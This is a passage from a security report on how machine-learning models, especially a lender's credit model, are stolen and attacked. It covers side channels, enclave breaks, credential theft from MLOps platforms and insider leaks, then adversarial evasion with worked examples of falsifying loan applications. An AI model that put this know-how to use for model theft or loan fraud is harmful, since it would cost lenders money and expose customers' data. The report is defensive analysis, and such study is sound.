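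Faster chips do many calculations at once, which makes the signals harder to separate. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University attacked Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks in small devices. They recorded the emissions from one layer, compared them with recordings of candidate layers run on the same kind of chip, kept the best match and moved on to the next layer. This identified the layers' settings, such as their type and size, with 99.91% accuracy. It took about three hours per layer, so a network with 50 layers would take about six days. The attack didn't recover the parameters, so an attacker would still have to train a surrogate, although knowing the architecture would help.

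*BarraCUDA*, which Péter Horváth and colleagues presented in 2025, recovered parameters from a more powerful kind of chip, the graphics processors on Nvidia's small Jetson boards, but it also relied on electromagnetic measurements at close range. An earlier review, *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, found practical limits to many attacks of this type and confirmed them in experiments on a commercial accelerator. So physical side channels are a real risk for a valuable model in a device that an attacker can buy and take to a laboratory, but they are an unlikely way to steal a model from a bank's servers.

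Some side channels need no probe, because a program can measure how another program on the same processor uses the cache, a small, fast memory that the two share. Huang and colleagues' DeepCache attack infers the types and settings of a model's layers from this activity. However, an attacker who controls the whole phone can usually copy the model from memory with less effort.

Similar measurements can reveal the customer's data instead of the model. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied models that run on a personal computer and answer questions about images. Some of these models divide an image into a number of pieces that depends on its shape. With one such model, square images took about 2.3 times as long to process as rectangular ones, which let another program on the computer identify the shape every time. Cache activity helped distinguish X-rays from text documents.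 A bank that processes identity documents on a shared computer should consider this risk separately from model theft, since it exists even if the model is public.

### Secure enclaves and confidential computing

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory can't be read by the rest of the machine's software, even the operating system, or by administrators. Many phones have a version called Arm TrustZone. On servers, the same approach is called confidential computing, and the main versions are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers it for graphics processors.

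To use an enclave, the owner sends it the encrypted model. The enclave produces an attestation, which is a statement identifying the hardware and the software running on it, signed with a key built into the processor. The owner checks the signature and only then releases the decryption key. This blocks the usual attack on an encrypted model, because the decrypted parameters never appear in memory that other software can read. It doesn't prevent extraction, since people who query the model still see its answers.

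Few phone apps have used enclaves for their models, and Deng and colleagues found none that did. Enclaves on phones often have little memory, and software inside them can't easily use the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with models in Sun's survey used. Newer systems have reduced the slowdown from running models in enclaves. Huang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM, which runs a language model inside TrustZone, slows the first token by 5% to 28% and later tokens by 1% to 5%. But they note that phones still lack widely used tools for building enclaves into ordinary apps.

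A design that uses fewer resources keeps only part of the model in the enclave and disguises the rest. With one method, NNSplitter, hiding 0.002% of the weights reduced the accuracy of the exposed part to 10%. The disguise can fail if the developer started from a public model. Researchers recovered a language model's private weights with an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the disguised weights with those of the original public model. A bank that customises a public model should therefore be careful about protecting only part of it.

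Enclaves on servers face a different attacker, someone who can open the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The enclaves encrypt their memory, but in the systems attacked, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. An attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

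WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used this to recover the key an Intel SGX processor uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can pretend to be a genuine enclave, and a model's owner who trusts the attestation will send the attacker the decryption key. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could make a job on an Nvidia graphics processor appear protected when it wasn't. The third attack, Battering RAM, by a team led by KU Leuven, used an interposer costing about $50 to redirect memory addresses. This broke the protections of SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with older DDR4 memory.

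Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the memory, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia pointed to physical security as a further safeguard. The reply is consistent with the companies' published threat models, and the attacks are hard to carry out unnoticed in a well-guarded data centre. TEE.fail, for example, requires administrator access to the machine as well as physical access to its memory. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the hosting company, whose staff are most likely to have both kinds of access.

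How well an enclave protects a lender's model therefore depends on where the machine is. If a large cloud provider hosts the model, the enclave protects it from other customers and remote administrators, but the lender still relies on the provider to control who enters the building. If the lender installs the model on a server in a broker's office, the broker can open the machine, and the lender should assume that a determined broker could get the parameters.

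## Copying a model from the systems that build and host it

A bank that keeps its model off customers' phones still has copies in many places. Data scientists train the model on one system, store it on another and run it on a third, and backups may keep old versions for years. An intruder in one of these systems may find the parameter file, which gives them an exact copy without querying the model. They may also find the training data, which they can use to train a close copy.

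### Where the copies are

The table lists the stages of a typical model's life, from training data to retirement. Firms arrange these stages differently, and a small lender may run several of them on one machine.

| Stage | What a thief can find there | Common weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data store | Training data, enough to train a close copy | Far more people can read the data than need it | Grant access by project; log large downloads |
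| Notebook, where data scientists write and run code | The code that prepares the inputs, often with passwords to other systems | Passwords typed into the code | Keep passwords in a separate secure store; require a second login factor |
| Training job | Code, data and finished parameters together | A poisoned dependency (outside software that the job installs); an account with excessive permissions | Approved software versions only; no unnecessary outgoing connections; an account limited to that job's data |
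| Checkpoint storage, for versions saved during training | Nearly finished parameters | Old files that nobody deletes | Delete on a schedule; restrict and log reading |
| Registry, the catalogue of finished models | Every version of every model | A stolen credential that can only read | Second login factor; alerts on unusual downloads |
| Container image, the software package that the serving system runs | Preprocessing code, and often the parameters | An image store open to outsiders or all staff | Private image store; load the parameters separately |
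| Serving system | Parameters in memory, the threshold, logs of inputs and outputs | A hosting platform that shares accounts between models | A separate account for each model |
| Backup | Old and current parameters and data | Looser access rules than the original system has | Encrypt with separate keys; delete when no longer required |
| Supplier | Whatever it builds, stores or runs | Security that the lender can't inspect | Contract terms and audits; share scores instead of files |
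| Staff | Anything their job lets them open | An insider who copies a file | Fewer people with read access; remove access when they leave |

Retired models need protection too, because a new version often resembles the old one. Suppose last year's version of the invented lender's model was z = 1.9·x1 − 2.9·x2 + 0.5, with the same approval threshold. For an applicant with a debt input of 0.4, the income cut-off is about 45,620 under the old model and about 44,770 under the current one. A fraudster using the old file would declare about 850 more income than necessary and still get the loan.

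### The Microsoft exercise

Microsoft once had its own staff attack an internal service in a red-team exercise. The service ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and used machine learning to choose the physical machine that would run each container or virtual machine a user requested. Hyrum Anderson of the company's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group described the exercise at a USENIX conference, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reported his talk.

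The team started with valid credentials for the service, assuming a real attacker could get them through phishing or a reused password. They found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the model's data collection. They used these to train their own version, which Anderson called a "poor man's" replica and thought was probably not identical to the real model. They then used the replica to search for resource requests that would overload a physical machine. Working offline mattered to them because they didn't know what logging or monitoring Microsoft had attached to the real model.

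The team then logged in through a different account and made those requests. They filled the resulting virtual machines with programs that used a lot of processor time and memory, which left too little for the other containers on the same physical machine.

MITRE's catalogue gives a different version in case AML.CS0010. The team entered the network with a valid account, then found and took the model file and the training data. They used the stolen model to design inputs offline, tested them on the production model through an exposed programming interface, and then carried out the attack. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) repeats this version and classifies it as a white-box attack.

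These are almost certainly two accounts of one exercise, although neither refers to the other. An earlier version of the MITRE case, on a copy of the project's *Case Studies Page*, lists the Azure Trustworthy ML team, which was Anderson's group, as one of the two teams involved. Both accounts also describe using a valid login and preparing offline, with the aim of disrupting an internal Azure service.

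The accounts differ on whether the team stole the production model or trained a surrogate from its data, and on whether the team tested its inputs on the production model before the attack. Anderson's version deserves more weight because it is more detailed and comes from a member of one of the teams. The short summary in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists "exfiltrating data" as a step, which fits either version. The exercise is therefore good evidence that readable training data can be enough for a successful attack, but weak evidence that anyone took a parameter file.

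A lender with a logistic model would be more exposed than Microsoft was, because anyone who trains on the same data with the same settings gets almost the same parameters. The lender should restrict access to its training data as tightly as access to the model. Many firms probably don't, because analysts and auditors also need the data.

### Notebooks, training jobs and stored models

Someone with a stolen password may not need to know any machine learning to take a model. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins describes attacks that he and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out as security tests for clients. The attacks included copying models from registries. Hawkins doesn't name the clients or report how often the attacks failed.

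In one attack path, the attacker uses a phishing email to get into a data scientist's computer. The attacker then uses credentials found there to open a notebook containing a plain-text password for MLflow, which many teams use to record training runs and store finished models. With that password, the attacker can download a model and all its accompanying files.

Another path begins with credentials left in a public code repository. They belong to an account on Amazon's SageMaker platform with read-only access to models and stored files. This access is enough to copy a model, and firms often grant it freely because it can't break anything.

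Attackers can also reach a model through its training code. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker finds an access token on a shared drive and uses it to alter the code. The company's automation then runs the altered code, which gives the attacker control of the training machine. That machine may also hold training data and passwords for other systems. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to the code and by setting access tokens to expire.

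Hawkins and Chris Thompson had already shown in January 2025 how to take models from the registries of Azure ML, Vertex AI and BigML. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree from BigML, but a thief with the owner's credentials could just download it. Platforms sometimes expose credentials themselves. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* cites an earlier flaw that caused Azure ML to write credentials in plain text to some of its storage.

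Hawkins suggests detecting theft from SageMaker by looking for an account that lists the models, looks up their details and downloads files, all within 24 hours. A data scientist might do all this on a normal working day, so the alert would probably work better if it were also based on the time, the location and the number of models. For MLflow, the operator has to turn on the necessary logging when starting the server. A firm that hasn't done so may be unable to tell afterwards whether anyone took a model.

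Controls on the model registry don't protect copies stored elsewhere. The security company Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models in container registries, where firms keep the software packages that their serving systems run. Many were in a standard format that other software can open. People could have copied these models, but the finding doesn't show that anyone did. Some may have been public models to begin with, so the count is a poor guide to how many were valuable.

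### Flaws in a shared hosting platform

An attacker can copy a firm's model through a flaw in the platform that hosts it, even if the firm protects its passwords. In November 2024, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, disclosed two such flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models (The Hacker News, 2024).

According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, training jobs ran under an account that could read, change and delete all stored files in a customer's project, and read all its database tables. A user with permission to start a training job could therefore read data the customer never meant them to see. For a lender, that could include the loan records behind its credit model.

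The second flaw gave access to the models themselves. A model file can contain hidden code that runs when someone loads it, so an attacker could publish a poisoned model and wait for a data scientist to deploy it. The researchers deployed one in their own test project and gained an account with read-only permissions, which they used to copy the container images and parameter files of every model deployed there.

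They also copied adapters, the extra parameters that Google's platform adds when a customer fine-tunes a large language model. The platform's export function was switched off for these models, but the files were still readable in storage. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a thief who took one for a private Google model still couldn't run the complete model on their own hardware. An adapter for a public model would be much more useful.

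The researchers took models only from their own test project and reported no theft from customers. Google has fixed both flaws. Unit 42 recommends that firms let few people deploy models, keep test and production systems separate, and check every outside model before using it. Separation would have limited the damage here, because the poisoned model exposed the other models in the same project.

In June 2026, Unit 42 published Ori Hadad's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), which describes another flaw in the same platform. Google's software for uploading models gave its temporary storage a predictable name and didn't check who owned that storage. An attacker who set up storage under that name first would receive the customer's model. The attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the customer's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked if the customer hadn't already created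 the default storage in that region and hadn't chosen another location.

Hadad used the flaw to replace the uploaded model with a poisoned one, which had to happen within about 2.5 seconds. An attacker who only wanted to steal the model would not have to act that fast, because the upload already put it in the attacker's storage. After the poisoned model ran, Hadad could read files from other deployments in the test environment, including a complete model with its trained parameters.

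Google finished fixing the flaw in April 2026, and Unit 42 saw no sign that real attackers had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). The flaw was in software that customers install, so the fix protects only those who update. Customers can also name their own storage location for uploads.

### Poisoned dependencies and exposed tools

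Training a model usually means running dozens of software packages written by outsiders, with access to the model and its data. MITRE describes a case from late 2022 involving PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Someone uploaded a malicious package to a public repository under the same name as one that PyTorch's test version required, and the installer downloaded the malicious one instead.

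The package collected passwords and keys from the user's machine, along with the first 1,000 files in their home folder, and sent them to the attacker. A small credit model could easily have been among those files, though MITRE's account doesn't identify any stolen models. A firm can avoid this kind of mix-up by installing packages only from an internal store of approved versions.

Other tools are exposed because of how firms set them up. Ray, which spreads machine learning work over many computers, had an interface for starting jobs that didn't check whether the sender was authorised. Anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the cluster. Researchers found clusters on the open internet that ran production work for several organisations and stored cloud credentials. They also found signs that intruders had taken over some clusters and were using them to mine cryptocurrency.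 The intruders could have copied models, but MITRE's account includes no confirmed model theft.

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described similar intrusions into three tools that companies use to build AI systems: LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to model providers; RAGFlow, which supplies language models with a company's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. After the RAGFlow intrusion, attackers could intercept credentials for model providers and information about the models. In the Kestra intrusion, they collected data and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

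Microsoft describes real attacks in those two cases, but not confirmed model theft. A stolen provider credential lets an attacker query a model at the victim's expense, and perhaps reach a version that the victim has customised, but it doesn't usually let them download the parameters. Many intruders may not look for a credit model to steal, because mining pays immediately, whereas a thief has to find a use or a buyer for a stolen model.

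### Leaks by people with permission

The best-known leak of a large model didn't require a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA models and offered the parameters to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies of the model itself spread online to people who didn't have permission to use it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither company could get its files back. A lender takes the same risk when it sends its model to a broker or software supplier, and can avoid that risk by letting the other firm request scores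 instead.

Staff can leak a model in the same way. Departing employees have taken code from trading firms, and a model file may already be on an employee's computer. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that even AI labs sometimes keep parameters on researchers' laptops. Firms can limit this risk by letting staff run the model without being able to download it, but the data scientists who maintain it will still need more access.

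Employees can also reveal useful information without copying anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some technical knowledge. At a lender, this might be the list of model inputs, how the lender scales them, or the approval threshold. Any of these would help someone who had stolen only the parameter file.

### RAND's five security levels

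RAND's 2024 report is about protecting the parameters of the most advanced AI models. It is based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company of one of the co-authors, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* notes that RAND sorts them into nine categories:

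- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including extraction
- reaching protected data or networks by difficult means, such as eavesdropping
- getting physical access to the machines
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribing or planting an employee

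The Microsoft, IBM and Unit 42 cases mostly involve credentials, unauthorised code and access control, which are usual concerns for any company's security team. A bank therefore has to include the notebooks, training machines and registries in its existing security programme, but it doesn't need a completely new one for its models.

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. RAND wrote the levels for leading AI developers, so the last column below is this report's judgement of which organisations each level suits.

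| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | The minimum for any firm |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | An ordinary firm with a model of modest value |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million | A bank or lender whose model controls large payments |
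| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Leading AI developers; a few financial institutions that states may target |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | Developers of models that matter to national security |

An ordinary firm should aim for SL2. A bank with a valuable fraud or credit model should aim for SL3, because organised criminals and insiders are most likely to profit from stealing the model. SL4 and SL5 assume a state attacker. A state that wanted to disrupt a country's payments might attack a bank, but the bank's payment systems would probably be a more attractive target than its credit model.

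The levels help a firm decide which attackers to plan for, but they don't measure how secure the firm is. RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts sometimes disagreed considerably. The lower levels are also less novel than they appear in the framework. RAND's follow-up report of July 2026, which adapts the levels to technical know-how, says that its lower-level measures largely match normal industry practice.

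### Why small models are harder to guard

Part of RAND's advice depends on the size of the model files. The largest models take up terabytes, so RAND expects copying them to be easier to notice or prevent. If a company blocked any account that sent more than a gigabyte a day outside its network, a thief who stayed under the limit would need nearly three years to take a one-terabyte model. LLaMA 65B, at about 130 gigabytes, would take over four months. A five-megabyte credit model would use 0.5% of one day's limit and would fit in an ordinary email.

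Some models are much smaller. The model Hadad uploaded in the Vertex AI test was a 601-byte file, about the size of 100 words of plain text. The 31 parameters of a logistic model with 30 inputs would fit on a sheet of paper, and an employee could photograph them from a screen. RAND considers parameters easier to protect than an architecture because an engineer can remember an architecture, but a small credit model's parameters are almost as hard to protect as its architecture.

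RAND considers training data hard to keep secret because AI developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from suppliers. A lender's loan records, however, are mostly private. They are also usually much larger than the model, so limits on outgoing data may still catch someone taking all of them. The parameter file is small enough that a thief could send it many times over before the transfer looked unusual, so the lender has to control who can read it.

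## What a copy adds to an attack

An attacker can get a wrong decision from a model without copying it, by sending slightly different inputs until one succeeds. A copy lets them do most of this trial and error on their own computer, but the final input still has to work on the original. For someone who wants only one loan, making a copy may take more queries than it saves.

### Why attackers want a copy

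Someone with a copy can calculate its gradient to find which inputs to change, as a researcher did with the copied NeuralHash network. An attacker can also run unlimited trials on a copy, without fees or delays.

The owner of the original has no record of these trials, which mattered to Microsoft's red team. An attacker can also study the copy once and use the results many times. Researchers who studied Cylance's malware detector, for example, got hundreds of malicious files past it with one trick.

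How useful each advantage is depends on the model. A fraudster can guess without a gradient that a lender prefers higher incomes, but may care a great deal about leaving no trail of test applications. Against a fraud model that combines dozens of inputs, an attacker would probably guess badly without the gradient.

An attack designed on an exact copy is a white-box attack on the original, and it will work there too if the preprocessing and threshold also match. An attacker who has only a surrogate relies on transfer, a form of black-box attack that involves crafting inputs that fool the surrogate and hoping they also fool the original. In the other kinds of black-box attack, the attacker has no copy and queries the original directly.

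### The smallest change that works

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, treat evasion as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. Adding a limit on what an applicant can enter, the problem for the invented lender is:

minimise d(x, x′), such that the lender approves x′ and x′ is permitted

Here x is the honest application, x′ is the altered one, and d measures the distance between them, for instance the size of the lie about income. The last condition rules out applications that would fail for other reasons, such as a negative income or a debt figure that contradicts the credit file.

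The lender refuses the applicant at (0.5, 0.3), who earns 15,000, because its model gives a p of 0.646. If the applicant can lie only about income and has the copy made earlier from rounded scores, z = 1.95·x1 − 2.93·x2 + 0.49, then the copy's z must fall from 0.586 to −1.386. This requires raising x2 by 1.972/2.93, or 0.673, which means declaring an income of about 48,640. The lender's own model then gives a p of 0.195 and approves the loan. The smallest income that would have worked is about 48,100, so the copy's error led the applicant to declare only about 500 more than necessary.

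The copy's error could also have led the applicant to raise x2 too little. Suppose another copy is correct except that its income weight is −3.2 instead of −3. Using this copy, the applicant would raise x2 by only 0.602, and the real lender would calculate a p of 0.23 and refuse the application. The applicant can guard against this by aiming for a p of 0.15 on the copy instead of 0.20. They would then raise x2 by 0.711, and the lender's p would be 0.18. A margin like this makes a rough copy usable, but a larger lie is easier for the lender to catch.

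### Projected gradient descent

When the attacker can change several inputs and the model is more complicated, one division isn't enough. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps and stays within a fixed limit on the total change. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the rule for each step as:

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α·sign(∇L(x(t))))

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct one, so the attacker wants to increase it. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves the point back inside the limit if the step has gone outside it.

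Suppose the same applicant can understate the debt input by at most 0.2 and overstate the income input by at most 0.8. For a refused applicant, increasing the loss means lowering p, so each step reduces debt and raises income. With α = 0.2, the attack on the copy goes like this:

| Step | Before projection | After projection | p on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.64 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.40 |
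| 2 | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.17 |

The copy now approves the application, and so does the lender's model, with p = 0.168. PGD doesn't find the smallest change, but the attacker can freely work backwards on the copy to find a smaller one. With the debt input at 0.3, the copy still approves an income input of 0.84, and so does the lender's model, so declaring an income of 42,000 instead of 45,000 is enough.

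The lender's formula is so simple that the direction of the steps never changes. In a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker recalculates it after each step, which is easy with a copy.

Some inputs in real applications also depend on each other. A monthly instalment, for example, has to match the loan's amount, term and interest rate. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of PGD that adds a penalty for breaking such rules and repairs the application after each step. Tree models have no useful gradient, so the paper uses a genetic search for them, which keeps a set of altered applications and repeatedly recombines the best ones. This requires many trials, which take little effort on a copy but would be conspicuous at a lender.

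### Attacking without a copy

If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient with one query for the original application and one for each input they change. That makes three queries for the invented lender and 31 for a model with 30 inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so people attacking image models usually estimate the gradient from a sample of random changes instead. For a logistic model that returns exact scores, the queries needed to estimate one gradient are also enough to work out all the parameters and so copy the model.

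If the model returns only decisions, an attacker without a copy has to search for the boundary. Suppose the applicant at (0.5, 0.3) searches for the income cut-off between inputs of 0.3 and 1.3, halving the range each time. The lender refuses them at a declared income of 40,000 and approves them at 52,500, so they try 46,250, then 49,375, 47,813, 48,594 and 48,203. After these seven applications, they know the cut-off to within 0.01, or about 400 a year.

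Someone who just wanted the loan would have stopped at the second application, which stated an income about 4,400 higher than necessary. Even then, the lender would have two applications from the same person with very different incomes, compared with only one from the fraudster who had the copy. After seven applications, it would have a clear record of someone testing its model.

Varying a single input doesn't reveal the best combination of changes. Chen and colleagues solve this by finding a point on the boundary, then submitting small random variations of it. They average the changes that had the desired result with the reverse of those that didn't. At the lender, this average would point towards more income and less debt, in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2. The attack steps in that direction, searches for the boundary again and repeats.

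*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compares attacks of this type on a neural network that classifies photographs. The paper counts a query as flagged if the network still gives the answer the attacker is trying to avoid.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Median queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole image | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Whole image | 4,555 | 84% |
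| Sign-OPT | Whole image | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Whole image | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Each pixel | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Each pixel | 328 | 74% |

These counts depend on how small the change has to be. Debenedetti and colleagues also report that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, over 20 times the figure in the table.

The number of flagged queries matters more than the total if each flagged query has consequences, as it does for a card thief making test payments. The researchers designed variants of the attacks that reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but these usually needed more unflagged ones. Their variant of RayS, for example, made less than half as many flagged queries but two to three times as many unflagged ones. For HopSkipJump, the whole-image variant cut flagged queries by at most 44% and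 needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones.

There is less evidence for tabular models. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack that queries models only for their decisions succeeded on more than 95% of inputs to several credit-approval models. The attack was limited to ten iterations, but an iteration can take more than one query, so the result isn't comparable with those in the table. The attack also uses SHAP values to choose which features to change. An attacker who sees only decisions wouldn't normally have these values, but could estimate them on a copy.

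### When a copy is worth making

Suppose that making a copy takes Q queries, attacking the original directly takes q queries per fraudulent application, and an attack designed on the copy takes t queries per application to confirm that it works. For N applications, the direct attack takes N·q queries and the attack with a copy takes Q + N·t. The copy saves queries when:

N > Q/(q − t)

If Q is 10,000, q is 500 and t is 1, the threshold is 10,000/499, or just over 20 applications. An attacker with 20 applications would use 10,000 queries directly and 10,020 with a copy. With 21 applications, the attacker would use 10,500 directly and 10,021 with a copy. Extraction is therefore a poor choice for someone with a single application, but it can make sense for a gang with many stolen identities.

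Copying the invented lender's model from decisions alone took 21 queries. Each application then takes one query to confirm, compared with seven for a direct attack, so copying lowers the total number of queries from the fourth application onward. With exact scores, copying takes only three queries and lowers the total from the first application. The same is true if the attacker took the model from an app or a server, because copying then takes no queries (Q = 0), though they may have spent money and taken risks to get it.

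This calculation holds only if every attack designed on the copy works. If only a share s of them transfer, and the attacker makes a direct attack whenever one fails, the copy saves s·q − t queries per application. The threshold becomes Q/(s·q − t). In the first example, if 40% of the attacks transfer, the attacker needs 51 applications instead of 21. At the invented lender, where a direct attack takes seven queries, a copy never saves queries if fewer than one attack in seven transfers.

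Debenedetti and colleagues suggest giving flagged queries extra weight. Suppose every query counts as 1 and a flag adds 100. If half of all queries get flagged, a direct attack totals 25,500 and extraction totals 510,000, so the attacker still needs 21 applications before extraction has the lower total. But if only 1% of the extraction queries get flagged, because most of them look ordinary, extraction totals 20,000, which is less than a single direct attack. A lender that offers unlimited online eligibility checks could therefore make a copy worthwhile even for a single large fraud.

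### The first attacks on hosted models

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed early on that an attack could transfer from a surrogate to a model whose details the attacker didn't know. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service, which trained a neural network on them and returned only labels.

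To make a surrogate, the researchers had MetaMind label a small set of digit images and trained their own network on the labels. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction that changed the surrogate's output, had MetaMind label the new images and trained again. Each round doubled the number of images. Querying MetaMind with random noise instead did not produce a useful surrogate.

MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered images designed using one surrogate. For a second surrogate, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded the set to 6,400 images. This surrogate correctly classified only 67% of ordinary digits, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images designed using it. The researchers repeated the attack on Amazon's and Google's services, using logistic regression as the surrogate. After 800 queries, Amazon's model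 misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

The researchers had trained all of these models in their own accounts, so they hadn't attacked another customer. They also changed each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, a large change when applied to a whole image. In a linear model, changing every input by up to ε can move z by up to ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the weights average 0.1 in size, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.3 can move z by about 23.5. With the same average weight size, changing each of a credit model's 30 inputs by 0.3 can move z by only 0.9.

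This may help explain why simple credit models seem more robust than Amazon's digit reader. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), PGD lowered a logistic regression's performance score from 0.702 to 0.666 and a neural network's from 0.698 to 0.587.

Papernot and colleagues also found an effective defence against their attack. They trained a digit reader on altered images as well as ordinary ones, a method called adversarial training. It misread only 1.31% of the images designed on a surrogate when the changes in training were as large as those in the attack, but 38.54% when they were half as large.

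### What affects transfer

An attack can succeed almost every time on the surrogate and still usually fail on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used one common network to design altered images, then tested them on seven others that had no defences. A basic iterative attack much like PGD fooled the first network 99.6% of the time. It fooled the three networks of the same general type 18% to 37% of the time, and the four transformers, which are a different type, 8% to 16% of the time.

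A better attack method can make up for much of this. Another method in the same comparison fooled the seven networks between 46% and 85% of the time. These surrogates weren't trained on the targets' outputs, so a surrogate made by extraction might do better.

In one test by Papernot's team, transfer ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the surrogate's architecture, and the largest drop came from removing the layers designed for images. The team nonetheless concluded that the surrogate's architecture made little difference. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can train several surrogates and use the one that works best.

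Attackers can also look for an input that fools several surrogates at once, which is called an ensemble attack. Of the two copies of the lender's model described above, the one with the income weight of −3.2 approves an income input of 0.902, which the real lender refuses. The copy made from rounded scores requires 0.973. An applicant who looks for an income that both copies approve declares 0.973 and gets the loan. Ensembles work best when the surrogates make different errors, and combining copies doesn't help if they all have the same error.

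Defences make it harder to predict how well an attack designed on one model will transfer to another. Awad and colleagues tested altered images on large networks with and without adversarial training, a defence against such images. Images designed on undefended surrogates left the defended networks with 48% accuracy, but those designed on defended surrogates reduced it to 13%. Defended surrogates also worked better against undefended networks, leaving them with 27% accuracy instead of 33%.

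Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, agree with Awad's team about defended targets but not about undefended ones. Across nine attacks and 181 models, they found that attacks transferred best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended networks on the larger of their two image sets, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points more than defended ones did. The results may differ because Awad's team allowed changes four times as large on the same set of images. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an owner can gain some protection by not revealing whether a model is defended.

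How much fidelity matters is less clear. Papernot's team found that a surrogate with 60% accuracy on traffic signs produced attacks that transferred as well as those from surrogates with 71%. But those figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that many studies measure transfer without measuring how good the copy is. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) questions whether a high-fidelity copy always behaves like its target. The Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier gives a reason for doubt, since the copies matched their target much less often on images altered to cause mistakes than on ordinary ones.

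For a loan application, the copy's accuracy near the approval threshold probably matters most, because the altered application ends up there. If the attacker aims to clear the threshold by a margin, the copy only has to get the direction of the change right and its size roughly right.

Published transfer rates can also be too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that designing every attack on a single undefended surrogate, a common test, can overstate how well attacks transfer. Attacks also sometimes transfer from language models with public parameters to closed ones.

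### Transfer between credit models

Djilani's team tested transfer on LCLD, a public credit-scoring data set with 28 inputs. The table shows how often three types of model still gave the right answer for the class under attack, for each model the team used to design the attack. XGBoost is a common boosted tree model, and VIME, RLN and STG are neural networks for tabular data.

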